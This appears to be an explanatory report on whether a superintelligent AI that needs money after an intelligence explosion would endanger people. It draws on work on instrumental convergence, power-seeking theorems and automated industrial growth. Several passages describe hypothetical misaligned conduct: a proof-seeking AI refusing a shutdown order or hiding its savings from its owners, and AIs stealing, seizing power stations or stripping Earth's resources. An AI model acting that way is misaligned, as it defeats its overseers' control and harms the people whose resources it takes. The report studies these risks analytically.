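# Would an AI that needs money after an intelligence explosion be a problem for humanity?

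## What does it mean for an AI to need money?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips, data centers, electricity and human labor, all of which belong to people. An AI that pursues a goal therefore needs money in the sense that it can achieve more if it can pay for these things. For now, this mostly concerns the companies that run the systems and pay the bills. It would matter more if AI systems came to far exceed human ability and traded on their own account, because they might then compete with people for the same resources or stop paying for them. Writers in philosophy, economics and AI safety have each studied parts of this problem, and they share a few terms.

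### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that they soon far exceed human ability. Many people call it "the singularity", as the novelist Vernor Vinge did when he predicted that it would happen between 2005 and 2030. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the singularity in Vinge's stories usually results from the runaway self-improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good had envisioned.

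*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an intelligence explosion, roughly, as a period when AI advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. AI systems take over AI research, which amounts to a larger and faster research staff, and that staff builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. The paper focuses on software because a better program can be used in research almost at once, while new chips and factories take years. If software improves quickly while the stock of chips barely grows, each chip does far more valuable work than before, and anyone who needs chips should expect to pay a high price for them.

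AI researchers call computing power "compute", a term that covers chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. Demand for compute was rising steeply well before anyone described an intelligence explosion as near. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used in notable frontier training runs, which produce new AI models, has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

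A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It remains hypothetical, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that researchers have no agreed technical threshold for it. An intelligence explosion is the fast route to superintelligence. A slower route would raise much the same questions about money but leave more time to answer them.

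Neither had arrived by late 2026. In September, Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, judged that the gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in November the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, mostly because of AI and with human researchers still in control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, so outsiders can only partly check METR's conclusions. At the end of November, Anthropic's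 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a model that builds its own successor without human intervention did not exist yet but could soon, according to the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026).

### Goals and means

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Money is the standard example of an instrumental goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction central to the study of advanced AI. His most compact treatment of it is *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a paper on what a superintelligent agent would be likely to do.

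Here, an AI "wants" something if, across many situations, it chooses actions that tend to bring that thing about. This doesn't imply that it feels anything. Bostrom compares this to people filling in their tax returns, which they have no drive to do but do anyway because many of their other plans would suffer if they didn't. An AI could likewise pursue money because its other plans would suffer without it.

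Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. He argues that any level of this skill could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, including ones no human has, such as calculating the decimals of pi forever. If he is right, we can't assume that a superintelligence would share human tastes, such as a desire for luxuries, or that it would care about people.

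An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what its makers or users intend. The difference can be small. For example, an AI that cares about people but overvalues mathematics is misaligned. Economic models of the problem assume a more extreme case, an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, so their results may not apply to milder cases.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. This is why money gets so much attention in this literature.

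### What money buys

Money is a claim on what other people own or make. An AI can't compute with money itself, but it can pay the owner of a data centre to run its programs. The owner accepts the money because they expect a grocer or a landlord to accept it in turn. Money is therefore useful only if other people own something worth having, are willing to part with it, and trust that the next person will take the money. It is an open question whether all of these conditions would outlast an intelligence explosion.

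People want money for many reasons that an AI would probably lack. Bostrom mentions comfort and convenience, as well as social reasons such as status, mates, friends and influence, which he thinks account for a great deal of human accumulation. An AI with no interest in being rich may still need things that money buys, such as chips to run on, electricity to power them and land for data centres. It may also need people to build and repair all this, at least until robots can, and services ranging from insurance to laboratory tests. Unless the people who own or supply these things give them away, the AI has to pay for them, persuade someone else to pay, or take them.

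Suppose a company sets a very capable AI to prove or refute the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The task is realistic. According to Outlook India, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its Claude model improved a related mathematical bound from 41.6% to 67.2% while attempting the hypothesis, and two mathematicians examined the result. In this example, the company gives its AI a starting budget and lets it earn more by writing software for customers.

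Mathematics keeps the example simple because the AI doesn't have to wait for laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics more than fields such as drug development, where researchers depend on slow and expensive experiments. The Riemann AI runs short of computing time, which money can buy.

How much research does a given sum buy? Chan and colleagues supply figures for a rough calculation. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues take this as the equivalent of one researcher's working day. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate something like 10¹³ tokens a day. Dividing one by the other gives

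10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or the daily work of twenty million researchers. The sum assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's systems do, and the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Suppose the Riemann AI rents one thousandth of that capacity. It gets 10¹⁰ tokens a day, enough to do the research a person would do in 20,000 days (anywhere from 2,000 to 200,000, given the uncertainty). At $10 per million tokens, a price chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, this costs $100,000 a day, or $5 for each day of a person's work. Another $100,000 would buy another 20,000 days of work.

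Doubling the spending would not double the progress, because extra researchers duplicate each other's efforts, as Chan and colleagues note, and some steps in a proof have to wait for others. Still, as long as one more dollar buys any progress, the AI has some reason to want it. How strong that reason is, and whether it ever disappears, depends on the AI's goal.

### How people could get hurt

The Riemann AI could harm people without wishing them any ill, and it could do so by three quite different routes.

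An AI that needs money might take what people own. It could break into a data centre and run on the machines there without paying, empty bank accounts by fraud, or, if it were powerful enough, seize power stations. In Bostrom's worst case, an agent that cares only about the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. He adds in a footnote that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources". Whether a powerful AI would behave like this depends on what it could get away with and what it could gain by trading instead.

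The AI might outbid people without breaking any law, and every seller would be happy to sell. Suppose a town's power station can supply 100 units of electricity, and households have been buying 80 of them at ten cents each. The AI wants 60 units and offers thirty cents each. If the station sells to the highest bidder, households must match that price or make do with the remaining 40 units, at least until somebody builds more capacity. The station's owner gets richer, and households with shares in the station may come out ahead, but other households are worse off.

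An AI's use of resources might also damage people's surroundings. Data centres and power stations give off heat, draw water and can pollute the air. The AI could harm a river without paying the people downstream, because they never put it up for sale. It could pay in full for its chips and electricity, leave food and housing as cheap as before, and still make a valley unpleasant to live in. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence's projects could easily use up far more than one planet's worth of resources, and on that scale the area affected would be the whole Earth.

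A remedy for one of these can be useless against another. Better computer security makes theft harder, but it doesn't lower an electricity price that a lawful buyer has driven up. Giving households more income helps them pay that price but doesn't clean up the river. The routes also differ in how powerful the AI must be. Outbidding people takes only a large budget, whereas seizing and holding a power station takes the ability to defeat whoever tries to retake it.

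### Whose goal the money serves

The example so far leaves open whom the Riemann AI is earning for. An AI that writes software for paying customers normally earns for an owner. The company holds the account, decides how to spend the money and can switch the system off. If such an AI makes an enormous fortune, much of the worry concerns the people who control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. Chan and colleagues similarly fear that an intelligence explosion could erode the checks that companies, states and branches of government place on one another. Even an AI that does exactly what its owner says can harm other people, because it can outbid households and pollute rivers on the owner's behalf.

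In other cases, an AI earns money for a goal of its own and decides where the money goes. The name on the bank account doesn't reliably show who controls the money, since a company can own the account on paper while the AI controls every payment.

The two kinds of AI can look alike for a long time. The Riemann AI might have the final goal of doing what the company wants, and pursue the proof only because the company asked for it. Or its training might have gone slightly wrong and made the proof itself its final goal, in which case it would be misaligned. Either way, it would work hard, sell software and spend the proceeds on computing time, so its accounts would look the same.

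Suppose the company orders the AI to stop and hand over the $40 million it has saved, because the directors would rather spend the money on something else. An AI that serves the company hands it over, but an AI whose final goal is the proof has a reason to refuse, or to move the money beforehand to somewhere the company can't reach, because it could use the money to buy more computing time.

Some cases fall in between. A rich man might set an AI to earn money for a cause he believes in, then die without naming anyone who can change its instructions. The AI still serves the goal he chose, and may do so exactly as he intended. But nobody is left who can tell it to stop, and the people who share a power grid with it would have as little say as if the goal were the AI's own.

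## Would money still matter after an intelligence explosion?

Whoever the Riemann AI earns for, its savings are useful only while others have something to sell it. An AI is more likely to stop needing money because it controls everything it uses than because goods have become free. Some writers expect technology to make goods so plentiful that nobody would bother to charge for them. That may be true of many goods, but probably not of the ones a powerful AI would want most.

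### Plenty, and what would stay scarce

In *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* (March 2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suspected that money matters only because people live with relative material scarcity. He thought that nanotechnology and its successors would radically reduce that scarcity, and that economic thinking would then lose most of its importance. He offered this claim about money as an intuition and didn't argue for it at length. His essay is mostly about companies, which he expected to resist a future without money because they exist to make profits for shareholders.

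The computer scientist Bill Hibbard disagreed six days later. Hibbard (2012), in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, names three things that would probably keep their economic value. The first is "intelligent matter", which for now means human brains. Technology might produce far more of it, but the amount would still be finite, and Hibbard sees no limit to how much some people would want to add to their own minds. The second is influence over public policy, such as rules on what goals superintelligent AIs may have. The third is land on Earth. Engineers might build more land, like the artificial ring in Larry Niven's novel *Ringworld*, but this would take enormous amounts of energy and the area would still be finite. Hibbard's other candidates are usable energy, certain chemical elements and paintings by Vermeer.

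A Vermeer is scarce because nobody can make another one. Factories can keep making chips, but chips stay scarce if demand grows as fast as supply. If the Riemann AI had a thousand times as much computing time, it would try a thousand times as many lines of attack and still have use for more. An anonymous commenter on Goertzel's essay made a similar point about people, writing that with plentiful energy he would want to send a spaceship to Alpha Centauri and his neighbour would want a floating Disneyland. But people who have eaten enough bread don't want more, even if it's free. So Goertzel may well be right about bread and chairs, but the Riemann AI needs computing time.

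### Prices and plans

Money may survive an intelligence explosion because a world with many independent owners needs prices. This is a better argument than scarcity, which doesn't guarantee on its own that money survives. An army, for example, moves scarce fuel between its units by order, and no unit pays another.

Suppose a fire closes a large copper mine. The price of copper goes up, and thousands of buyers who have never heard of the fire use less of it, each giving up the uses they value least. A cable maker switches to aluminium, and the Riemann AI puts off building a data centre. None of them needs to know what the others want the copper for. An official rationing the copper would have to ask buyers how much they need, and they would all have a reason to exaggerate. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this difficulty if the buyers are separate AIs with different goals, so they would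 probably use prices too, though perhaps no human would see those prices.

The exception is an economy that a single system, such as a superintelligence, plans as a whole. Such a planner might have no use for money. It would still have to work out how much of one thing it gives up to get another, and economists call the resulting numbers shadow prices. But the planner would use these only in its calculations, and nobody would earn or spend anything.

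If there are many owners, money might buy more than it does now. A rich investor today can't simply buy a brilliant research team, because brilliant people are few and hard to recognise, and many of them care more about their own projects than about pay. But a buyer can run as many copies of a brilliant AI system as they can afford chips for.

### The limits that remain

Energy is plentiful, but fast growth could still make it scarce. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people produce energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Production could therefore grow 10,000-fold, or double about thirteen times, before it matched that sunlight. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that limit in about thirteen years.

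Land would run short sooner. In a 2026 series of calculations on how fast an automated economy could grow, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, considers a solar power system that covers all the land on Earth. It would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses today. Power use would reach that level after only eight or nine doublings, and the system would leave people nowhere to live or farm, so sunny land near roads would become expensive long before then.

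Most materials would get more expensive rather than run out. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds enough iron and aluminium for an economy many times the size of today's. But in an economy ten times as large, copper miners would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper, down from roughly 0.5% today, and would need about 3.3 times as much equipment for each tonne of metal. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is more limited, because building the machinery for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* concludes that progress in software, chip technology and chip production must each level off eventually too.

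Time would also be scarce. A factory takes months to build even when nothing else is lacking (Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days), and anyone who wants machines this year has to outbid other buyers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first because investors would compete for machinery and construction workers. He also calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. So even if Goertzel's age of plenty arrives, many things might first become more expensive.

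Hibbard therefore seems right that things worth paying for would remain. Whether an AI would have to pay for them depends on how much of its supply chain people control. At first, an AI depends on factories and power stations that people run. Later it might command robots that build more robots, while still buying land and energy. Eventually it might control its whole supply chain and no longer need anyone's consent.

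### Stage one: people run the factories

In 2026, renting one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, costs about $2.50 an hour, according to the figures Binder uses. A server with eight current chips costs about $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply. The $100,000 that the Riemann AI spends each day would rent about 1,700 H100s running continuously. Its $40 million in savings would cover 400 days of that spending, or buy 94 servers at the higher price.

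The AI's money pays technicians in chip factories, electricians and truck drivers, and any of them can refuse it. The data centre can close the AI's account, the bank can freeze its money, and the workers can walk out of the power station. A single refusal may not achieve much, because the AI can rent chips from somebody else. Refusal works when many people refuse together, for example through a law, or when the people who refuse are the only makers of a part the AI needs.

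High-precision reducers, the gearing in a robot's joints, are an example of such a part. *How fast could robot production scale up?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and could make about 500,000 a year before running out of reducers. If the companies that make reducers stopped selling them, they could hold up an AI however much money it had.

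Until there are enough robots, an AI that wants something built has to hire people. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe this as the first phase of an industrial explosion, with AI directing human workers, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* Binder thinks factories might well employ more people during the early boom. People would then earn good wages building the machines that replace them. Their power to refuse would be greatest shortly before they lost it, when refusing would also cost them the most in lost wages.

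### Stage two: robots build robots

Once robots can build and repair other robots, the AI no longer has to pay wages. It still has to buy land, minerals, and either electricity or sites to generate it. People can still refuse to sell to the AI or vote to restrict it, but they can no longer stop it by going on strike.

Suppose the Riemann AI wants land for solar panels and offers a rancher $5 million for a desert ranch that earns $50,000 a year. She can say no, but then the AI will make the same offer to her neighbour. Binder expects something similar to happen between governments. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will go up in another state, which will collect the profits. If the United States bans them, China may not. To work, a ban would have to hold everywhere for as long as any country could get rich by breaking it.

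In stage one, the AI held money and relied on people to give it something in return. After the rancher sells her ranch, she is in a similar position. She holds $5 million and relies on AIs to keep selling to her, because they run the factories that make much of what she wants to buy. If they stopped selling to her, her money would buy only what other people still made, and she would no longer have the ranch.

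In a discussion of Binder's calculations, one reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that automated factories could keep expanding on a planet whose native creatures bought nothing. If the creatures lived on top of a resource the factories needed, whoever ran the factories could trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them, and the economy would grow in every case. So growth in stage two doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to pay people, and the AI's choice will depend on how much of its resources each option would use.

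An AI can be in stage two for some goods and stage one for others. It might have millions of robots to build houses and solar panels but still need human engineers to run the chip factories. Those engineers could withhold chips, the good it wants most.

### Stage three: the AI needs nobody's consent

Now suppose the Riemann AI controls the mines, smelters, chip factories and power stations that it needs, and nobody can take them back. It can send copper to a smelter without paying anyone, and another $40 trillion wouldn't give it one more hour of computing. People can still refuse to sell to it, but they have nothing it needs to buy.

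An AI like this doesn't need money, but it may still want resources. Even if its supply chain is complete at its present size, it might want more land for solar panels, including land where people live. Its lack of need for money doesn't protect those people, and may make them less safe, since they can no longer bargain by withholding something.

To reach this stage, an AI must have both the supply chain and the power to keep it. It still needs consent if its factories stand on rented land under a government that can shut them down, and it still needs people who can make chips if it can't, even if it could defeat any army. Binder argues that an automated industrial sector would need no human labour and no inputs from the rest of the economy, so the supply chain looks technically possible. He doesn't claim that a single AI would own all of it. If several AIs of similar strength divided the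 industry between them, each would still want things the others held, and they would probably go on using money or something like it, though people might hold none.

### How long would the first two stages last?

Whether money would still matter depends partly on how fast an automated economy could grow. Today it makes little sense to build far more factories, because there would be nobody to work in them. If factories could also build their workers, their owners could keep using the output to build more factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the result an industrial explosion and suggests that output could double every few years or even months. In its simplest example, automated factories take two years to copy themselves, and three quarters of them are doing so at any time. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, so it doubles about every two and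 a half years.

Binder bases his estimate on 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if robots and AI did all the work. He assumes that nobody invents anything new and that production methods stay as they were in 2017. In the detailed version, he prices a robot at $30,000 and assumes that replacing a worker takes about as much computation as a human brain performs. Plausible estimates of that amount differ by a factor of ten thousand. If robots and computation were both ten times as expensive, the economy would still double in just over two years.

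In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder then relaxes the assumption about methods and redesigns production around cheap machine labour, using only techniques that exist or once did. In the last part, he asks how quickly a solar power system could reproduce itself with much better engineering. This gives a limit for energy supply, not a forecast for the whole economy.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
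|---|---|
| 2017 methods, all output reinvested | about 1 year |
| 2017 methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| 2017 methods, without fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Methods redesigned for cheap machine labour | 4 to 8 months |
| Advanced solar power, energy supply only | about 10 days to a month |

Growth would be slower at first than these numbers imply, because today's economy makes few of the machines that make other machines. Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, then about two years to double again.

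He also gives a simple model of the start. Suppose investors put a fraction *f* of today's yearly output into automated factories, which reinvest everything and so grow at a rate *g*. If it takes *c* dollars of equipment to produce one dollar of output a year, the new factories match the output of the old economy after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/f) years.

With round values of g = 0.6 and c = 3, this takes four and a half years if investors put in 13% of output, and twelve and a half years if they put in only 0.1%. (Binder's results are about five and twelve years.) Investing 130 times less doesn't triple the wait, because most of the growth comes from the factories' own reinvestment. A government that merely discouraged investment would therefore gain less time than it might expect.

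These estimates suggest that stage two could bring fierce competition for land within a decade or so. If energy production took four years to double, then two, and then one year for each further doubling, it would reach what solar panels on all of Earth's land could supply about twelve years after full automation. Growth would surely slow or move to the oceans or into space before reaching that limit.

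None of this tells us when, or whether, full automation will happen. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder about his work, objected that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That objection seems fair. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* accepts that an intelligence explosion is coming, yet forecasts growth orders of magnitude below what people who expect explosive growth predict. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes a more conventional projection, in which output nearly doubles over twenty years in the fastest case. That projection concerns AI that makes workers more productive, whereas Binder assumes AI that replaces them, so much of the gap comes from their different assumptions.

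In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reported no decisive evidence of such a singularity in the twelve indicators it follows.

Chips may be the longest-lasting bottleneck. One reader told Binder that chip production might be too complex to expand so quickly, however much anyone spent. Binder doubts this but says he hasn't investigated it in detail. If the reader is right, the Riemann AI could still need to pay a human chipmaker for every server, even with millions of robots under its control.

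## Why would an AI want more money than its task requires?

If the Riemann AI has to pay a chipmaker for every server, it will want enough money to buy the servers it needs. Someone hired to paint a fence wants only the price of the paint and a fee, but several writers argue that an AI might seek more than its task requires, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep gathering resources. Their argument works well for an AI that has one open-ended goal and can get resources easily. It works less well for an AI with a limited goal, or with many goals that limit one another. An AI could also want ever more money simply because its owner told it to make as much as possible.

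### The argument for gathering resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro starts with a system that considers the consequences of its actions and takes the ones it believes most likely to meet its goals. His later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), applies this to a chess-playing robot. The robot needs computing power to run its programs, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It would therefore try to get more of both, and a seemingly harmless interest in chess would give it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also prefer to get resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

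The argument has four premises:

1. The AI takes whichever action does most for its final goal.
2. It could do more for that goal if it had more resources.
3. Getting the resources sets the goal back by less than the resources then advance it.
4. The AI has no other goal that counts strongly enough against getting them.

If all four are true, the AI goes after the resources. Omohundro didn't think they always are. He describes drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a phrase Bostrom quotes, so on his view designers could give an AI a goal that holds it back.

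Bostrom gives the most support for the claims about usefulness and cost. He argues that with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, because an AI could turn them into faster computers, backups or defences. They would also become very cheap. Once an AI can build a spacecraft that copies itself, it only has to pay for one launch, and the copies can gradually settle much of the observable universe, so even a tiny benefit would justify the expense. A superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use material from other stars to work out better ways of running the planet and to strengthen its defences.

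Bostrom argues that impatience wouldn't necessarily make an AI lose interest in such slow projects. An AI that cares very little about resources it will gain in a hundred million years also cares very little about the resources it will have to use up then to get them.

The argument is much weaker when resources are expensive. Bostrom accepts that investing in more resources may often be a waste for an agent without this technology, and perhaps also for one with equally powerful rivals. The Riemann AI is in that position while people run the factories. Suppose an hour of computing time spent on a customer's software earns enough to rent two hours. The AI should take the job because it gains time for mathematics. But as it takes on more customers, it has to accept ones who pay less. Once an hour of work pays for only an hour of computing, further work adds no time for the proof. An AI that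 has to earn its money will therefore want more than it has, but only up to that point.

### Why indifference is no protection

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) mention his example and set out to express the general idea mathematically. They were responding in part to Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave people alone.

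Their model divides the universe into regions, such as the Earth and the asteroid belt. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. For example, it can't launch a rocket without fuel. An action can change the region, use up resources and produce new ones. A resource is anything that makes more actions possible, so fuel, machines and technical knowledge all count, and money would too. The regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources.

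When the agent stops, it gets a score for the final state of each region, and its total utility is the sum:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent follows whichever plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ stays the same whatever happens there.

Suppose people live in region h and the agent is indifferent to what happens there. Nothing it does there can raise its score directly, but it may find resources there that it can use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that may need some resources at first but later returns them and yields something new. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it.

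In the main theorem, u is the highest score the agent can reach in regions other than h without extra resources. If a cheap lunch in region h would supply what the agent needs for a plan that scores more than u in those other regions, then every optimal plan includes some action that produces resources in region h. This is because a plan that gains nothing from region h scores at most u elsewhere, and region h itself adds the same amount to both plans, so the plan that uses its resources has the higher total score.

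The result still holds if the agent cares a little about people. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of region h can make to the agent's score. The agent still takes resources from h if they let it score more than u + Δ elsewhere. Whether it takes them therefore depends on how much it cares about people compared with what it could do with their resources.

These theorems prove only that the agent takes at least one action in region h that produces resources, and putting up a single solar panel in a desert would count. For the claim that the agent strips the region bare, Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on an example they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a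 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Say the agent doesn't care about the people's region, which reads 1011, but does care about another region, which reads 0000. The agent burns all four of the people's bits, which might have stood for a city or a forest, and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. The people's region now reads XXXX. If the agent did care about the people's region, it would turn bits there into 1s or burn them, leaving at most one 0, whatever pattern the people preferred.

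An AI might use the Earth's resources even if there is far more energy elsewhere. In the model, the agent acts in every region at every step, so it can use the asteroids and the Earth at the same time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that anyone who expects it to spare the Earth must show that stripping the planet would take more resources than it yields. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules (3 kilowatt-hours) of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules (28 kilowatt-hours) of chemical energy in living matter. A real AI with a limited number of robots would have to decide where to send them first, and better sites in space might keep it busy for a while, but that would only delay its use of the Earth.

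The model also assumes conditions that favour the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that an agent that maximised its expected utility would have to be nearly omniscient, and that they can't tell when a more limited agent would start to behave this way. If people can defend their region, the agent has to spend resources on fighting them, and it may not gain more than it spends.

### When enough is enough

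The numbers in this example were invented for this report. Suppose an AI's output is the square root of its resources. It has 100 units, and people hold another 21. The AI produces √100 = 10 with its own units, and would produce √121 = 11 if it also had the people's.

Taking the people's resources also uses something up, say c units. The AI is then left with 121 − c units, which is more than 100 if c is below 21, so in that case it gains by taking them.

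The AI in this example gets less and less out of each extra unit, but people still aren't safe from it. An AI with 10,000 units produces 100, and another 21 units would raise this only to about 100.1. The AI is still better off if getting them uses up fewer than 21 units, because it uses up the same kind of units that it gains. The small gain helps people only if the AI cares about something else that could outweigh it.

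The outcome changes if the goal is bounded. Suppose the AI needs an output of 10 and has no use for more. It can produce that with its own 100 units, so it would gain nothing from the other 21, and even the slightest downside to taking them would be a reason to leave them alone. "Make 32 paperclips" is a bounded goal, unlike "make as many paperclips as possible."

A limited goal protects people only if the AI can reach it with the resources it already has. The Riemann AI needs only one proof, after which more computing time is useless to it, but nobody knows how much computing it will take to find one. There might be no proof from the usual axioms of mathematics, in which case the search would never end. Until it succeeds, the AI has the same reason to gather resources as an AI with an open-ended goal.

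The AI must also be able to tell that it has reached the goal. Bostrom points out in a footnote that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each further check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking as long as it had nothing better to do.

Uncertainty does bring this motive back, as Bostrom says, but only in a very weak form that a slight dislike of using resources can cancel. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and each check halves the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.5 percentage points to its confidence, the second adds 0.25, and the twentieth adds about a millionth of a point. The gain never reaches zero, but if the AI counts each check as a loss equal to a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, it will stop after 23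 checks. Seizing a power station to recount paperclips might also lead people to fight back and destroy the paperclips.

It isn't clear that such tiny gains should count as promoting a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The twentieth check qualifies if anything that raises the chance of success, however slightly, promotes the goal, but it might not qualify on a stricter account.

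Designers could also build an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, because building a second, powerful AI that does maximise would certainly be good enough. The designers would have to rule out that plan or give the AI some reason to prefer modest ones.

### Do most goals favour power?

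Bostrom's thesis concerns a wide range of goals, so a few examples can't establish it. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the thesis precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains their theorems in detail before criticising them.

A patient agent might have to choose between shutting down, which leaves it in one state forever, and staying on, which lets it move to any of three other states and remain there. If we assign four different rewards to these states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward a quarter of the time, so the agent should stay on the other three quarters of the time. We can work this out without knowing the agent's goal because staying on leaves more states open.

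Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from state s onwards if it follows the best plan. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because power should concern the future. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a gain next period relative to the same gain now. The fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

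Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers all the options of another, or an equivalent set under different labels, the first has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of options tends to be optimal if the agent can't reach those options any other way. The theorems assume a finite number of states, fixed rewards for being in them and an agent that always finds the best plan. None of the theorems involves money, but Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

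In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about the agent's surroundings. He considers an agent that makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and eventually reaches one of several outcomes. He measures the agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to those outcomes. He then asks what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals except that it prefers some outcomes to others and maximises expected utility.

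Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals will almost certainly choose one position over another if it lets the agent do everything the other would and also improve on it in every direction, whatever the agent wants. The agent will also accept some risk to get there. He gives money, energy and compute as examples of what might put an agent in such a position. He adds that this is quite idealised, since real resources don't help with every possible end. Real choices also usually close off some options while opening others.

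In many of those cases, we can't tell which choice gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney's proof uses an example with ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8.3% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other nine equally should rule out the one it dreads. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest should raise the probability of the one it wants, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of about 11%. No ranking of the two options by power would predict both agents' choices.

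The Riemann AI might face a similar choice between keeping its $40 million in cash and spending it all on a data centre. Cash can buy many things, while a data centre is useful for little besides computing. An AI that badly needs to avoid a shutdown might keep the cash to pay for lawyers or somewhere else to run its software. An AI that cares only about speed would buy the data centre. Both are ways of gaining power, so we can't tell from the general thesis which one to expect.

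The thesis predicts more when an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, which Tarsney describes as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents would want such power, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot to try for it. He thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world of many strong rivals, where no agent has a good chance of such power and trying for it is dangerous.

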